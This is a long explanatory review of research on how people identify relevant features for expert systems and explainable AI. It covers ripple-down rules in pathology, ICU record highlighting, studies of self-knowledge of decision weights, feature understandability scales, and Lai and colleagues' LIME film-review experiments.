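The median time to add a rule is a minute or two, which is consistent with records from one laboratory. Its pathologists added 3,000 rules over eight years, spending about 28 hours on them in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. The total is at most about 98 hours, or two minutes a rule. Adding a rule is quick because the pathologist has already read the report, rejected the comment and seen what is wrong with it. The two minutes cover only the selection of features, and the laboratory was already paying for the rest of the work. By comparison, an interview using the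 critical decision method takes about two hours for a single incident.

Accuracy is harder to judge. Beamtree's *White Paper Auto Validation RippleDown BMT* (2023), a vendor's document, covers more than 7.5 million reports that 12 laboratories processed between April and September 2011. The software passed 85.4% of them without sending them to a person to check. It holds back patterns that it does not recognise or that a pathologist has told it to hold back, so this figure reflects how far the laboratories trusted their rules, not how often the software was wrong. Many of the reports were probably easy, too. In the GARVAN-ES1 data that Kang and colleagues used, a program that never made a comment would have been right 77.3% of the time.

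These records are good evidence that professionals will answer questions about features for years, with little effort, when the questions arise from cases they are already reading. They don't show how often the method fails to reach regular use, because the appendix lists only applications that did. In all but one of these, someone with earlier direct experience of the method had promoted it. Many of the figures also come from the company's own documents, and Paul Compton, who helped invent the method, has a small shareholding in the company.

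It is also impossible to tell from the records whether working from cases made the difference, because no laboratory had a second group of pathologists write general rules for the same reports. Ripple-down systems have other advantages that could explain their success. Experts enter rules without going through an engineer, and a new rule can't undo old ones. Both would help even if the experts wrote their rules without looking at a case.

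Researchers at IBM cleaned up Indian street addresses with ripple-down rules, a commercial tool and two methods that learn from data, and compared the results. All four performed similarly on addresses from the region the training data came from. On addresses from the whole of India, the ripple-down rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like. This suggests that, unlike in the soybean study, features chosen by people can work where learned ones fail. But the IBM team also wrote some of its rules without working from a case, so the result does not show that examples work better than general questions.

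The cancer registries in the United States, like ripple-down systems, ask a specialist for reasons just after the specialist has corrected the software. The registries do not show an earlier case for comparison, so the specialist can mark any relevant passage, including one that an earlier case might also contain. In both kinds of system, the expert sees the software's conclusion before giving a reason, which may influence the answer.

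### Marking what matters in intensive-care records

If experts give reasons only when the software is wrong, nobody learns which features they relied on in the cases it got right. In *Using machine learning to selectively highlight patient information* (King, Cooper and colleagues, 2019), physicians at the University of Pittsburgh instead marked everything they considered relevant in each patient's record. The researchers wanted to help intensive-care physicians prepare for morning rounds, where one team member summarises each patient's condition for the others. In the test cases, a record held 109 items on average, such as blood glucose levels or drug doses, and physicians considered about 23 of them relevant.

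Eleven physicians reviewed 178 past cases of acute kidney failure or acute respiratory failure. For each case, the physician first studied the patient's record up to a certain morning. The next 24 hours of data then appeared on the screen, and the physician prepared to present the case. Finally, a checkbox appeared beside every item, and the physician ticked the pertinent ones. This is open-ended input with yes-or-no answers, although the checkboxes may also have reminded physicians of items they would not have thought of. The researchers treated every unticked item as irrelevant, so they did not have to guess at negative examples as Lai and colleagues did. However, this means that an item a physician overlooked counts as a rejection.

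The researchers then trained a separate model for each item to predict, from the patient's data, whether a physician would tick it. Of 865 possible items, only 80 had enough data for a model, and 25 of those models performed well enough to be tested on new patients. Twelve physicians, five of whom had taken part in the first stage, reviewed 18 new cases. They considered 52% of the items the system highlighted relevant, compared with 15% of items highlighted at random. The system found 77% of the relevant items among the 25 kinds it had models for, but only 43% of all relevant items.

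The drop from 77% to 43% shows a drawback of relying on cases alone. The system could learn nothing about a drug that few of the 178 patients had received. A physician answering an abstract question could have named it immediately.

King and colleagues also measured whether the highlights saved time. Physicians took an average of 140 seconds to prepare a case with the ordinary display and 146 seconds with the highlights added, a difference that could easily be due to chance. When the system showed only the highlighted items, they took 115 seconds. They then saw the full record and could revise what they had said, and in 18% of these cases they made a revision that they thought would have a major impact on the patient's care. Highlights of this quality evidently can't replace the full record. The researchers hid the other items only for the experiment and did not propose doing so in a hospital.

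The marking itself is a bigger obstacle to using such a system. A pathologist adds a ripple-down rule in a minute or two, and only after a mistake, whereas these physicians had to go through a whole record and tick about 20 boxes. In *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data*, King, Cooper and colleagues (2020) call this infeasible in routine practice and try using eye movements instead. An inexpensive eye tracker had recorded where the physicians looked while preparing their cases, and the researchers counted an item as relevant if a physician had looked at it for at least a quarter of a second. They trained 68 pairs of models on 134 of the original cases, one model in each pair from the ticks and the other from the eye movements. They found no overall difference in how well the two kinds of model predicted what physicians ticked in new cases.

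This result supports eye tracking less than it seems to, because many models in both groups were poor. The score is the chance that a model ranks a case in which a physician ticked the item above one in which nobody did, so guessing scores 0.5. Of the 68 models trained on ticks, 27 scored below that. Small numbers of cases were probably one reason. Another was that physicians sometimes ticked different items for the same patient, which limits how well any single model can predict their choices. A glance is also weaker evidence than a tick that an item matters, since a physician may look at a result and decide it is unimportant.

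The scores for individual items suggest where examples are most useful. Physicians ticked creatinine, a standard measure of kidney function, in 59 of the 68 test reviews, yet the model trained on ticks scored only 0.47 for it. A fixed instruction to show creatinine would have been right most of the time, and any of these physicians could probably have given it without seeing a patient. Alanine aminotransferase, a liver enzyme, was relevant in only 10 reviews, and the model identified those patients almost perfectly, scoring 0.97. A fixed list of important tests would have worked badly here, whereas the marked examples showed when the test mattered. A physician might have been able to state that condition as a general rule, but none was asked to in either study.

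## Stated importance compared with importance inferred from judgements

If the physicians had stated general rules, researchers could have compared those rules with the boxes the physicians ticked. Psychologists have made similar comparisons for decades using judgement analysis, which checks the weights people state against those inferred from their judgements. If people describe their judgements badly, a designer has some reason to distrust their general statements about features.

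### Recovering weights from judgements

Suppose a bank wants to know how a loan officer weighs applicants' incomes against their missed payments. The comparison takes four steps:

1. The officer rates a large number of applications. All of them list the same features, but the values vary.
2. The researcher fits a regression, which finds the weights that come closest to reproducing the officer's ratings.
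3. The officer states how much each feature counted, for example by dividing 100 points among them.
4. The researcher compares the stated weights with the inferred ones.

Shanteau (1980), in *The Concept of Weight in Judgment and Decision Making*, reviewed how different theories define weight. One of them, social judgement theory, uses this linear model for the regression:

$$Y_j = \sum_{i=1}^{I} b_i x_{ij}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{I} b_i = 1$$

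Here $Y_j$ is the judgement of case $j$, $I$ is the number of features, and $b_i$ is the weight of feature $i$. The value of feature $i$ in case $j$ is $x_{ij}$, which the researcher first converts to a scale that all the features share, typically from 1 to 20. If the weights are 0.6 for income and 0.4 for payment record, an applicant who scores 10 on income and 15 on payment record gets a judgement of $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 15 = 12$. Because the weights add up to 1, the weight of one feature can rise only if the weight of another falls.

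The inferred weights can mislead if the model doesn't match how people decide. A weighted sum can't express a rule such as "income matters only if the applicant has missed a payment", just as separate word scores can't show that "expecting" cancels "bad". If applicants with high incomes also have large savings, the regression can't show which of the two the officer used. Some people may not decide by adding up weighted features at all. *Classifying strategy use in multiattribute subjective choice* estimates each person's strategy as well as their weights in surveys about political candidates, because a mixture of strategies can distort conclusions about how important a feature is to people overall.

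Researchers using judgement analysis also never ask the officer an example-based question, such as which features matter in a particular application. They compare the officer's general statements with the officer's judgements of cases. A large gap between the two would show that people's general statements misdescribe their judgements, but not that people describe their judgements more accurately when they have an example in front of them.

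### How well people know their own weights

In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people are largely unaware of what influences their judgements, and that the reasons they give are mostly theories they form afterwards. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) reports that Nisbett and Wilson supported this claim with six experiments. Shadbolt's warning about spurious reasons concerned experts, but this argument applies to everyone, including people answering example-based questions. If people can't observe what influenced a judgement, keeping the case on the screen won't change that, although it may help them form a better theory.

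Two studies of people's ordinary work also found little self-knowledge. In *Justice judgments*, 49 employees rated the fairness of 56 performance appraisals from their own organisation. They judged similar situations quite consistently, so they had a policy to describe, but their descriptions showed limited insight into it. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* asked 32 British family doctors to pick out their own prescribing policies from sets that also included their colleagues'. The doctors were no better at recognising policies they had stated than policies the researchers had inferred from their prescribing. Perhaps they had put their stated policies together only when asked, as Compton and Jansen believed experts do when they justify a decision.

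Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, measured the gap more closely. Participants imagined choosing a high school for their child. They made 14 choices, each between three invented schools that differed on seven features, such as graduation rate and average test score. Each feature had five possible levels. From the choices, the researchers estimated the value that each person placed on each level, and then calculated the inferred weight of feature $j$ as a percentage:

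$$\text{weight}_j = 100 \times \frac{\max U_j - \min U_j}{\sum_i (\max U_i - \min U_i)}$$

$U_j$ is the set of values the person placed on the five levels of feature $j$, and the sum runs over all the features. A feature gets a large weight if moving from its worst level to its best makes a large difference to the person.

After the choices, participants rated how important each feature was to them from 1 to 9, then stated what percentage of their decisions had depended on it. For each feature, the researchers calculated the correlation across participants between these answers and the inferred weights, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. Even participants with perfect self-knowledge would not produce a correlation of 1, because 14 choices give only a rough estimate of a person's weights. The researchers therefore simulated respondents who chose strictly according to the participants'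 stated percentages, and ran the same analysis on them.

| Participants | Importance rating and inferred weight | Stated percentage and inferred weight | Simulated respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 191 adults, mainly academic features | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| 202 parents of teenagers, same features | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| 214 adults, academic and other features | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| 998 adults, most of whom also saw an overall grade for each school | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.69 to 0.75 |

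Participants did much worse than the simulated respondents in every study. Parents did no better than other people, though they had more reason to have thought about schools. Cash and Oppenheimer note that earlier research usually found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between two measures of the same person's weights, so schools are not an unusually difficult subject.

The comparison with simulated respondents is a little harsh, however, because they always picked the school with the highest total. A real parent who knows their own priorities may still choose carelessly once or twice in 14 attempts. The gap also had a modest practical effect. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated that weighting the features by the stated percentages would have changed between 16% and 21% of the choices.

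The importance ratings come closest to an abstract question in this research, because participants rated what matters to them, not what mattered in the choices they had just made. In all four studies, the ratings matched those choices less closely than the stated percentages did. This slightly favours questions about particular decisions, but none of the differences was statistically significant, and the two questions used different scales. Participants also answered both questions after seeing 42 schools, so neither was purely abstract.

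### Better results with more choices

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) found much better self-knowledge. The researchers recruited 300 people for each of three studies. Participants each made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, with nine features of each option set out in a table. They then reported how much they had cared about each feature. For each person, the researchers correlated the nine stated weights with the nine inferred from their choices. The correlation averaged 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes, and 0.57 in the study of films.

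The figures may be higher partly because the researchers allowed for people who don't weigh every feature. Researchers in the 1970s and 1980s had assumed that everyone multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, but only 40% of these participants did so. The rest used shortcuts, such as basing the decision on a single feature, treating every feature they considered as equally important, or noting only which option was better on each feature, not by how much. If researchers fit a weighted model to someone who takes a shortcut, the inferred weights may be wrong, and that person's accurate report will appear inaccurate.

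Some of the accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the studies of homes relied on a single feature and could get a perfect score by naming it. Without these participants, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films. Participants' knowledge of which features they had ignored doesn't explain the result either. When Morris and colleagues counted only the three features that each person weighted most, the averages were 0.71 and 0.80 for homes and 0.42 for films.

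People might also have worked out their weights from their own choices, or from common knowledge about what renters want. To test this, the researchers showed each participant's choices to another person, who tried to guess the weights and was paid more for accurate guesses. These observers averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, so the participants knew something that observers could not infer. Morris and colleagues think this was probably direct awareness of how they had chosen, but accept that it could have been other private knowledge, such as memories of earlier choices. The observers' score for homes also shows that people can partly recover someone's weights by inference alone.

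Participants knew less about how they had combined the features. Only 35% and 36% of those choosing homes, and 47% of those choosing films, correctly reported which shortcuts they had and hadn't used, though guessing would have produced about 17%. A system can therefore rely more on a person's account of which features counted than on their account of how they combined them. Accuracy also varied widely between people. Differences in how they chose, how well the model fitted their choices and how well they understood the questions explained at most about a quarter of this variation. None of the personal characteristics measured, such as reasoning ability or experience of choosing homes or films, consistently predicted accuracy. People who described themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate, so a designer can't identify good informants by asking people how insightful they are.

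The pessimism that followed Nisbett and Wilson's paper seems to have gone too far, at least for choices like these. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the average correlation for homes. The mean prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80.

The figures for schools and homes are not directly comparable. The school correlations measure whether people who *say* they care more than others about test scores really do, a comparison that depends on everyone using the scale in the same way. The home correlations measure whether each person put nine features in roughly the right proportions. Morris and colleagues also had 100 choices from each person, about the number their simulations indicated they needed to measure one person's weights accurately. They told participants at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing, which people rarely do in ordinary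 life.

In both experiments, people described their weights after working through a series of cases. The results for homes suggest that people who have just judged many examples can accurately answer a question about features in general. Nobody asked them the question beforehand, so the results don't show how they would have answered it then. A designer who wants general answers could still have people judge some cases first.

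People can also tell what influenced their judgement more easily when a table names nine features than when they read a film review. The renter can see the word "kitchen" in every choice, while the reader of a review has to notice that a phrase affected their judgement. Morris and colleagues accept that people may be less aware of less explicit features.

### Why "how important is income?" has no single answer

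Even someone with perfect self-knowledge can't give a correct general weight for a feature until they know how much it varies. Suppose the loan officer follows a fixed rule, which raises an applicant's score by 0.5 points for every 10,000 of income and lowers it by 1 point for every missed payment. At one branch, incomes differ by up to 60,000 and nobody has missed more than two payments. At another branch, incomes differ by only 20,000, but some applicants have missed five payments. The most that each feature can move the score is its effect per unit multiplied by its range:

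| | Income | Missed payments | Income's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First branch | 0.5 × 6 = 3 points | 1 × 2 = 2 points | 60% |
| Second branch | 0.5 × 2 = 1 point | 1 × 5 = 5 points | 17% |

Income is the more important feature at the first branch and much less important than the other feature at the second, although both branches use the same rule. The last column follows Cash and Oppenheimer's formula, which compares the best and worst levels of each feature. Regression weights behave similarly when the researcher rescales every feature to the same range, because each weight then measures the effect of moving from the feature's lowest value to its highest.

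If the officer says that income makes up 40% of the decision, a researcher at the first branch would conclude that the officer underestimates its influence, and a researcher at the second would conclude that the officer overestimates it. Both would blame poor self-knowledge, but the officer may have had a different set of applicants in mind. This could explain some of the gap between stated and inferred weights in judgement analysis. It is less likely to explain the results for schools, because Cash and Oppenheimer told participants what the five levels of each feature were. An abstract question without this information could get worse answers than theirs did.

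Some of the theories that Shanteau reviewed count range as part of a feature's weight, while others count it as part of the value that a person assigns to each level. One of the theories reviewed, behavioural decision theory, obtains weights by asking people directly, with questions such as "how important is cost in selecting a car". Shanteau also repeats a warning from the decision theorists Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa, whose model multiplies each feature by a constant. The constants look just like weights, but Keeney and Raiffa insisted that they "do not indicate the relative importance of the attributes".

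Decision theorists in this tradition avoid the problem by asking about trade-offs. The researcher offers a choice between, say, an older car for $3,000 that does 20 miles to the gallon and a newer one for $5,000 that does 30, and changes the numbers until the person has no preference. If asked this way, the loan officer would say that an extra 20,000 of income makes up for one missed payment, which is true at both branches. A designer can also state the range in an otherwise general question, such as "Which matters more, a rise in income from 20,000 to 80,000 or a fall in missed payments from two to none?" A question can therefore be precise without being based on a real applicant.

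Conversely, an example doesn't always make a question precise. An income of 30,000 lowers an applicant's score by half a point compared with an income of 40,000, but by 3 points compared with one of 90,000. The officer can see the applicant's income but still has to decide what to compare it with. Ripple-down systems settle this by displaying an earlier case beside the new one. The difficulty is smaller for film reviews, where a word is either present or absent, but it remains. "Masterpiece" may be decisive in the few reviews that contain it and make no difference to the rest, so a reader asked how important the word is in general could reasonably say "very" or "hardly at all".

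### Questionnaires about features in general

Some researchers in explainable AI still ask people about features without showing them a case. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Feature Understandability Scale for Human-Centred Explainable AI*, wanted to know which features people understand well enough for an explanation to mention them. For example, a rejected applicant can understand "your income was too low" but would be puzzled by "your character was too low".

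The scale has eight statements for numerical features and nine for categories, and people mark their agreement with each from 1 to 5. Most of the statements are about understanding, such as "I know what this feature measures". Three appear in both versions and are about the feature's role in the decision:

- "In my opinion, the feature should be used to predict the outcome."
- "I think that the feature is important for the outcome."
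- "I think it is fair that the feature influences the outcome."

These three are abstract questions about relevance. They ask for an opinion on what should matter, so the findings on self-knowledge are not direct evidence against them.

To develop the scale, the researchers interviewed six experts, held two small focus groups and collected comments on the wording from 89 people. They then asked 1,440 people to each rate three of nine features from medicine, lending and hiring, including body mass index, credit score and highest degree. They used half the data to find groups of statements that people tended to answer alike and to cut 28 statements down to the final lists. They then checked that the same groups appeared in the other half. The statements about understanding formed one group and the three about the decision formed another. A model with two groups fitted the answers far better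 than one with a single group.

This kind of validation shows that people answer related statements consistently. It doesn't show that someone who claims to know what body mass index measures could explain it, and the novices whom Burton and colleagues questioned show how easily people can sound informed. The two groups of statements also measure different things. For numerical features, the correlation between them was only 0.44 in the second half of the data. One focus group member mentioned the use of postcodes in mortgage decisions, which people can understand and still consider unfair. Rossberg and colleagues replied that fairness was separate from understanding, yet the final scale includes a statement about fairness. If a designer averages all the answers, a postcode will seem harder to understand because people object to its use.

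In a follow-up, *Integrating Feature Understandability into Feature Selection for Human-Centred Tabular Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) used the scores to decide which features a model should rely on. Their sample question about credit scores gives the range, from 18.4 to 118.65, and states what the feature is used to predict. It also asks people to imagine reading that a customer was refused a loan "because their Credit Score was 56.95". People see how an explanation would use the feature but learn nothing else about the customer.

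The researchers collected about 30 ratings per feature for two datasets, one on customers leaving a telephone company and one on medical signs of smoking. For each dataset, they trained one model on the five most informative features and another on the five that people understood best from a shortlist of eight or nine informative features. The models were about equally accurate. In the smoking data, the second model used age and weight instead of serum creatinine and a liver enzyme.

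It is less clear that the explanations improved. When 59 people rated them on a scale from 10 to 50, explanations using the understandable features scored about 1 point higher for the telephone data and 0.1 higher for the smoking data, and either difference could easily be due to chance. Another 60 people saw two explanations of the same prediction side by side and chose the one they understood better. They preferred the one with the understandable features in 185 of 300 comparisons for the telephone data and 200 of 300 for the smoking data, both well above chance. The direct comparison was probably more sensitive to small differences, but it measured which explanation people felt they understood better, and nobody tested their actual understanding.

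A scale like this suits decisions a designer must make before any cases or predictions exist, such as which features to build a model on or which terms to explain. One round of ratings covers every future case. The ratings apply only to the people who gave them, since intensive-care physicians, for example, would be unlikely to want creatinine replaced with weight. A single score per feature also can't show when the feature matters, which would be a problem for tests like alanine aminotransferase that are relevant to only a few patients.

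### More accurate, or only different

Suppose the loan officer says that income matters most in general, but picks missed payments as the relevant feature for a particular applicant. The two answers need not conflict. If the applicant earns an average income and has missed two payments, only the missed payments distinguish this applicant from a typical one with a clean record. The general answer would be in doubt only if the officer picked missed payments for most applicants. To check this, a designer has to collect answers about many cases and compare the overall pattern with the general statement.

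If the answers conflict, which one is better depends on what the system is for. If it has to predict the officer's decisions, it should use whichever answer predicts them better, and inferred weights are a sensible standard. They are a poor standard for what *should* count, because an officer's ratings might show a preference for applicants from certain neighbourhoods that the officer would reject on seeing it. The general statement "neighbourhood shouldn't matter" would then be the better guide, even though it describes the officer's behaviour badly. Morris and colleagues asked participants how a person should make the choices, but have not analysed the answers.

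A particular case can also distort an answer. Slovic and colleagues describe work by Nisbett and Eugene Borgida in which concrete information, even about a single case, could influence people much more than statistics about a whole population. A loan officer who reads that an applicant missed three payments while recovering from surgery may decide that missed payments are irrelevant in this case. The officer may have found a real exception missing from the general rule, or may be responding to a moving story. To help tell which, the designer can ask whether the officer would also overlook three missed payments if another applicant's file simply said "medical leave". If so, the rule needs an exception for illness; if not, the designer has reason to doubt the officer's first answer.

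## An experiment with open-ended answers and critiques

Lai and colleagues tried both of their recommended ways of asking about examples in a complete explainable-AI system, whereas the research on expert systems and self-knowledge had little to do with explaining a model's predictions. Some participants picked out the important words in ten film reviews on their own, while others critiqued the words a model had highlighted. The system then used their answers to select which highlights to keep in new reviews.

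### The model and its highlights

The reviews came from a collection of 50,000 posted on the film website IMDb, half positive and half negative, based on the score each reviewer gave the film. Lai and colleagues built their classifier on BERT, a language model that had already learned general patterns of English. They trained it on only 200 labelled reviews so that it would make mistakes for participants to catch. It classified 85.2% of the test reviews correctly, while the best systems at the time reached almost 95%.

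LIME scored how much each word contributed to a prediction. In the linear fit that produces these scores, Ribeiro and colleagues gave each altered copy $z$ of the text $x$ the weight

$$\pi_x(z) = \exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where $D$ is the distance between the two texts and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the weight falls. A copy at distance $\sigma$ counts about 37% as much as the original.

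The system highlighted the ten words with the highest scores, in blue if they pushed the prediction towards positive and in red if they pushed it towards negative. Darker shades marked words with a stronger effect. A review that the model predicted to be positive might have eight blue words and two red ones, so a participant could roughly guess the prediction by counting the words of each colour.

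Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on classifiers simple enough that the words they used could be identified, at most ten per review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words. BERT is far more complex, so LIME may have highlighted some of the odd words in the film reviews, such as "this" and "to", because of its approximation, not because BERT relied on them.

### Choosing which reviews to ask about

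People will only answer questions about a few reviews, so those reviews should contain words that come up often elsewhere. Lai and colleagues chose theirs with SP-LIME, a method from the same paper as LIME. Let $W_{ij}$ be the size of LIME's score for word $j$ in review $i$, or 0 if the explanation leaves the word out. The importance of the word across the whole collection is

$$I_j = \sqrt{\sum_i W_{ij}}$$

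and the value of a set of reviews is the total importance of all the different words in their explanations. In this invented collection of four reviews, the last column gives the value of each review on its own:

| | "great" | "boring" | "plot" | "waste" | "charming" | Value alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review A | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Review B | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Review C | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
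| Review D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Importance | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

SP-LIME first picks review A, which is worth 7. Reviews B and C would then add nothing, because A already covers all their words. The second pick is therefore D, even though it is worth least on its own. The method keeps picking the review that adds the most value until it has as many as the designer wants. This greedy approach can miss the best possible set, but Ribeiro and colleagues note that it always reaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the highest possible value.

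People seem to give more feedback when examples are chosen this way. Ribeiro and colleagues asked members of the public to mark words that the newsgroup classifier should stop using. Over three rounds, participants marked an average of 200 words when SP-LIME chose the texts and 157 when the texts were random.

However, the method is biased for a study of what people find relevant, because it gives weight only to words that the model uses. A reader might care about a word like "smiling", but LIME never highlights it, so it has an importance of 0 and doesn't help a review get selected, even when participants are going to pick words unaided. The model had also classified eight of the ten chosen reviews correctly, so participants who critiqued its highlights saw only two of its mistakes.

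### From answers to greyed-out words

The belief prediction model turns answers about ten reviews into guesses about new ones:

1. Each word that the participant marks as relevant becomes a positive label.
2. The system draws the same number of words at random from those the participant did not select, and labels them irrelevant.
3. It looks up a vector for each word, a list of 100 numbers from a published collection called GloVe. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The system ignores any word that isn't in the collection.
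4. It fits a logistic regression to the labels. For a word with vector $v$, the regression gives

$$P(\text{relevant}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + w \cdot v)}}$$

   where the fit determines the constant $b$ and the 100 weights in $w$.

5. In a new review, the system greys out any of LIME's ten words that the regression predicts the participant would consider irrelevant.

The vectors let the system make predictions about words it hasn't asked about. If someone marked "amazing", the system will probably keep "wonderful" highlighted too. Lai and colleagues chose logistic regression because a simple model can learn from little data, and they expected only about 100 labels from each person.

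Participants said outright in their critiques which words they rejected. These rejections proved unreliable, although they should have given critiques an advantage at the second step. Participants tended to disagree with any word that pointed against the overall sentiment of the review, even when its colour showed the right direction. One of the ten reviews recommends a film as something to laugh at, and its highlighted words included "fun", "good", "bad" and "annoying". A participant who decides that this review is positive may reject "bad" because it doesn't support that verdict, while still thinking it matters in film reviews generally.

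Lai and colleagues therefore ignored the rejections and used random unselected words as negative labels for both groups. Most words in a review are irrelevant, like "the" or "was", so a random draw is usually right. It can still mislabel a relevant word, particularly for critiques. If "smiling" is relevant but LIME did not highlight it, the system may learn that it is irrelevant.

### Participants' own answers

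The first study had 118 participants in three groups of about 40. One group picked words unaided, one critiqued highlights, and a control group answered no questions and later saw all of LIME's highlights. Everyone then judged the same 20 new reviews while seeing the model's predictions and explanations. Lai and colleagues selected the 20 so that the model was wrong about half of them, which made over-reliance easier to detect.

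Greying out words did not significantly change accuracy (p = 0.09) or over-reliance (p = 0.06). The open-ended group had the lowest accuracy and followed the most wrong predictions, but the differences were small. Participants' mistakes were concentrated on two of the 20 reviews, so the averages depend heavily on those two.

The questions changed people's opinions more than their performance. Both groups that had answered questions found the work more mentally demanding than the control group did, but they rated the AI as more useful and felt that they understood it better, although the difference in understanding was borderline for the open-ended group (p = 0.05). They judged the 20 reviews slightly faster, but timing began only after the questions, by which time they had practised on ten reviews.

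Participants who critiqued highlights marked an average of 51.9 different words as relevant, while those who picked words unaided gave 11.1, or about one new word per review. Adding an equal number of random negatives gives about 104 labels per person for critiques and about 22 for open-ended answers, which is little data for fitting a regression with 100 weights.

The open-ended answers also leaned towards praise. The ten words participants picked most often included "masterpiece", "amazing" and "enjoyable" but nothing negative, while the list from critiques included "annoying", "waste" and "worst". Systems trained on open-ended answers frequently greyed out "best" and "like", which express an opinion in many reviews. The model wrongly classified one rave review of a performance by the singer Deanna Durbin as negative. In that review, "this" and "to" stayed red for a participant who had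 picked words unaided, but the system greyed them out for a participant who had critiqued highlights.

Lai and colleagues conclude that critiques may produce more and better input. Critiques did produce more, but largely because participants had to judge each of ten supplied words, whereas someone writing words down could stop after one. Participants saw at most 100 different highlighted words, so they accepted at least half of them, and some participants may have accepted words they would never have suggested themselves.

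The evidence on quality is weaker. The words most often greyed out after critiques included "not", "no" and "bad", so these systems made obvious mistakes too. Critiques may also have produced better results because they gave five times as many positive labels. To test this, a researcher could train the belief prediction model on 11 randomly chosen words from each participant's critiques. If the greyed-out words were then as poor as those from open-ended answers, the number of words would explain the gap. Lai and colleagues accept that better prompts and incentives could improve open-ended input. For example, a form could ask for at least three words of praise and three of complaint.

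### A panel's critiques

Because giving input was tiring, the second study reused the answers from the first. Lai and colleagues took a majority vote among everyone who had critiqued highlights and trained one belief prediction model on the result. None of the 161 new participants answered questions beforehand. Some judged the same 20 reviews as before, and others judged 20 drawn at random for each person. The model was again wrong on about half of them. In each group, roughly half the participants saw all of LIME's highlights and the rest saw the version with words greyed out.

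On the random reviews, participants did much better with the greyed-out version:

| | All words highlighted | Irrelevant words greyed out |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the review correctly | 74.6% | 81.8% |
| Followed the model when it was wrong | 44.4% | 31.5% |
| Followed the model when it was right | 93.6% | 95.1% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true answer, model wrong | 35.9% | 43.5% |
| Highlighted words supporting the true answer, model right | 77.7% | 79.2% |

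The third row follows from the first two, because accuracy is the average of how often people followed right predictions and how often they rejected wrong ones. It shows that participants rejected more of the model's mistakes and went on accepting its correct predictions, so they did not become suspicious of the model in general.

The last two rows suggest how this happened. When the model misread a review, readers considered many of the words supporting its mistake irrelevant, such as "this". Greying them out raised the share of coloured words that supported the true answer. That share was still below half on average, so anyone who only counted colours would often still have followed the model. Presumably the weaker pattern prompted some participants to read the review more carefully.

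The benefit would probably be smaller than 7 percentage points in ordinary use, where this model would be wrong about 15% of reviews instead of 50%. If people followed right and wrong predictions at the same rates as in the study, their accuracy would rise from about 88% to 91%. But they might behave differently when mistakes are rare.

### Why the gain is hard to interpret

The two studies differed in whose answers the system used and in how Lai and colleagues chose the reviews. The second study's fixed sample makes it possible to separate these differences in part:

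| Whose answers | Reviews judged | Accuracy and over-reliance | Perceived understanding | Perceived usefulness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own | Fixed 20 | No significant change | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| Panel's | Fixed 20 | No significant change | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
| Panel's | Random 20 | Both better | Higher | No significant change | No significant change |
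| Participant's own | Random 20 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

A panel's answers didn't improve accuracy on the fixed reviews, where it tended to fall slightly, so pooling alone can't explain the improvement on the random ones. The effect depends on which reviews people read. Lai and colleagues reasonably put more trust in the random sample, which covers many more reviews, but the fixed sample had looked representative to them when they chose it. Nobody knows whether a participant's own answers would have helped on random reviews. With about 40 people in each group, the size of the gain is also uncertain.

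The studies also had no condition without highlights, so they don't show whether the greyed-out version is better than showing the prediction alone. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier experiments, one on judging sentiment in text and one on spotting deceptive text, and shows that tasks differ greatly in how much explanations add to what people can do without them. It recommends running a pilot without explanations first. The experiment on deceptive text also included a condition with random highlights. Lai and colleagues could have greyed out words at random to check that the benefit came from people's answers and not just from a less cluttered screen.

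The most important point for the paper's advice about examples is that nobody answered an abstract question. Many of the words most often greyed out, such as "this", "is" and "and", express no opinion about any film. A participant who had never seen a review, or a programmer with a standard list of common words, could have told the system to ignore such words and might have achieved much of the same improvement.

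The belief prediction model also turns answers about examples into something close to a general rule. It gives a word the same score wherever it appears, so "slow" is relevant either in every review or in none. This discards the context that was supposed to make examples valuable. Lai and colleagues acknowledge the simplification and suggest using word vectors that change with the context. The second study thus shows that a general word list compiled from people's answers about ten reviews can help other people judge new reviews, but not that asking about reviews is the best way to compile the list.

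The task was also easy, since almost any fluent reader can tell which words matter in a film review. Lai and colleagues caution that the benefit may disappear when the people giving input know little about the subject, and they suggest asking specialists in such cases. If the belief prediction model learned from the plausible but uninformed answers that novices gave Burton and colleagues, it could grey out the features that would have exposed a mistake.

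### Whether to ask the user or a panel

Lai and colleagues think that participants in the first study rated the AI as more useful because they had given their own input and felt in control of the explanations. The higher ratings disappeared when the answers came from a panel, which fits this account. But people who gave input had also read ten more reviews than the control group, and those who critiqued highlights had seen the AI at work, so they may have rated it higher because they were more familiar with it.

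Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, studied the effect of giving feedback that changes nothing. Participants checked a classifier that sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had contributed most. One group gave no feedback for the system to use, a second corrected its labels and rated its words, and a third also edited the list of words. The second and third groups believed the system learned from them between rounds, but its accuracy stayed at 80%.

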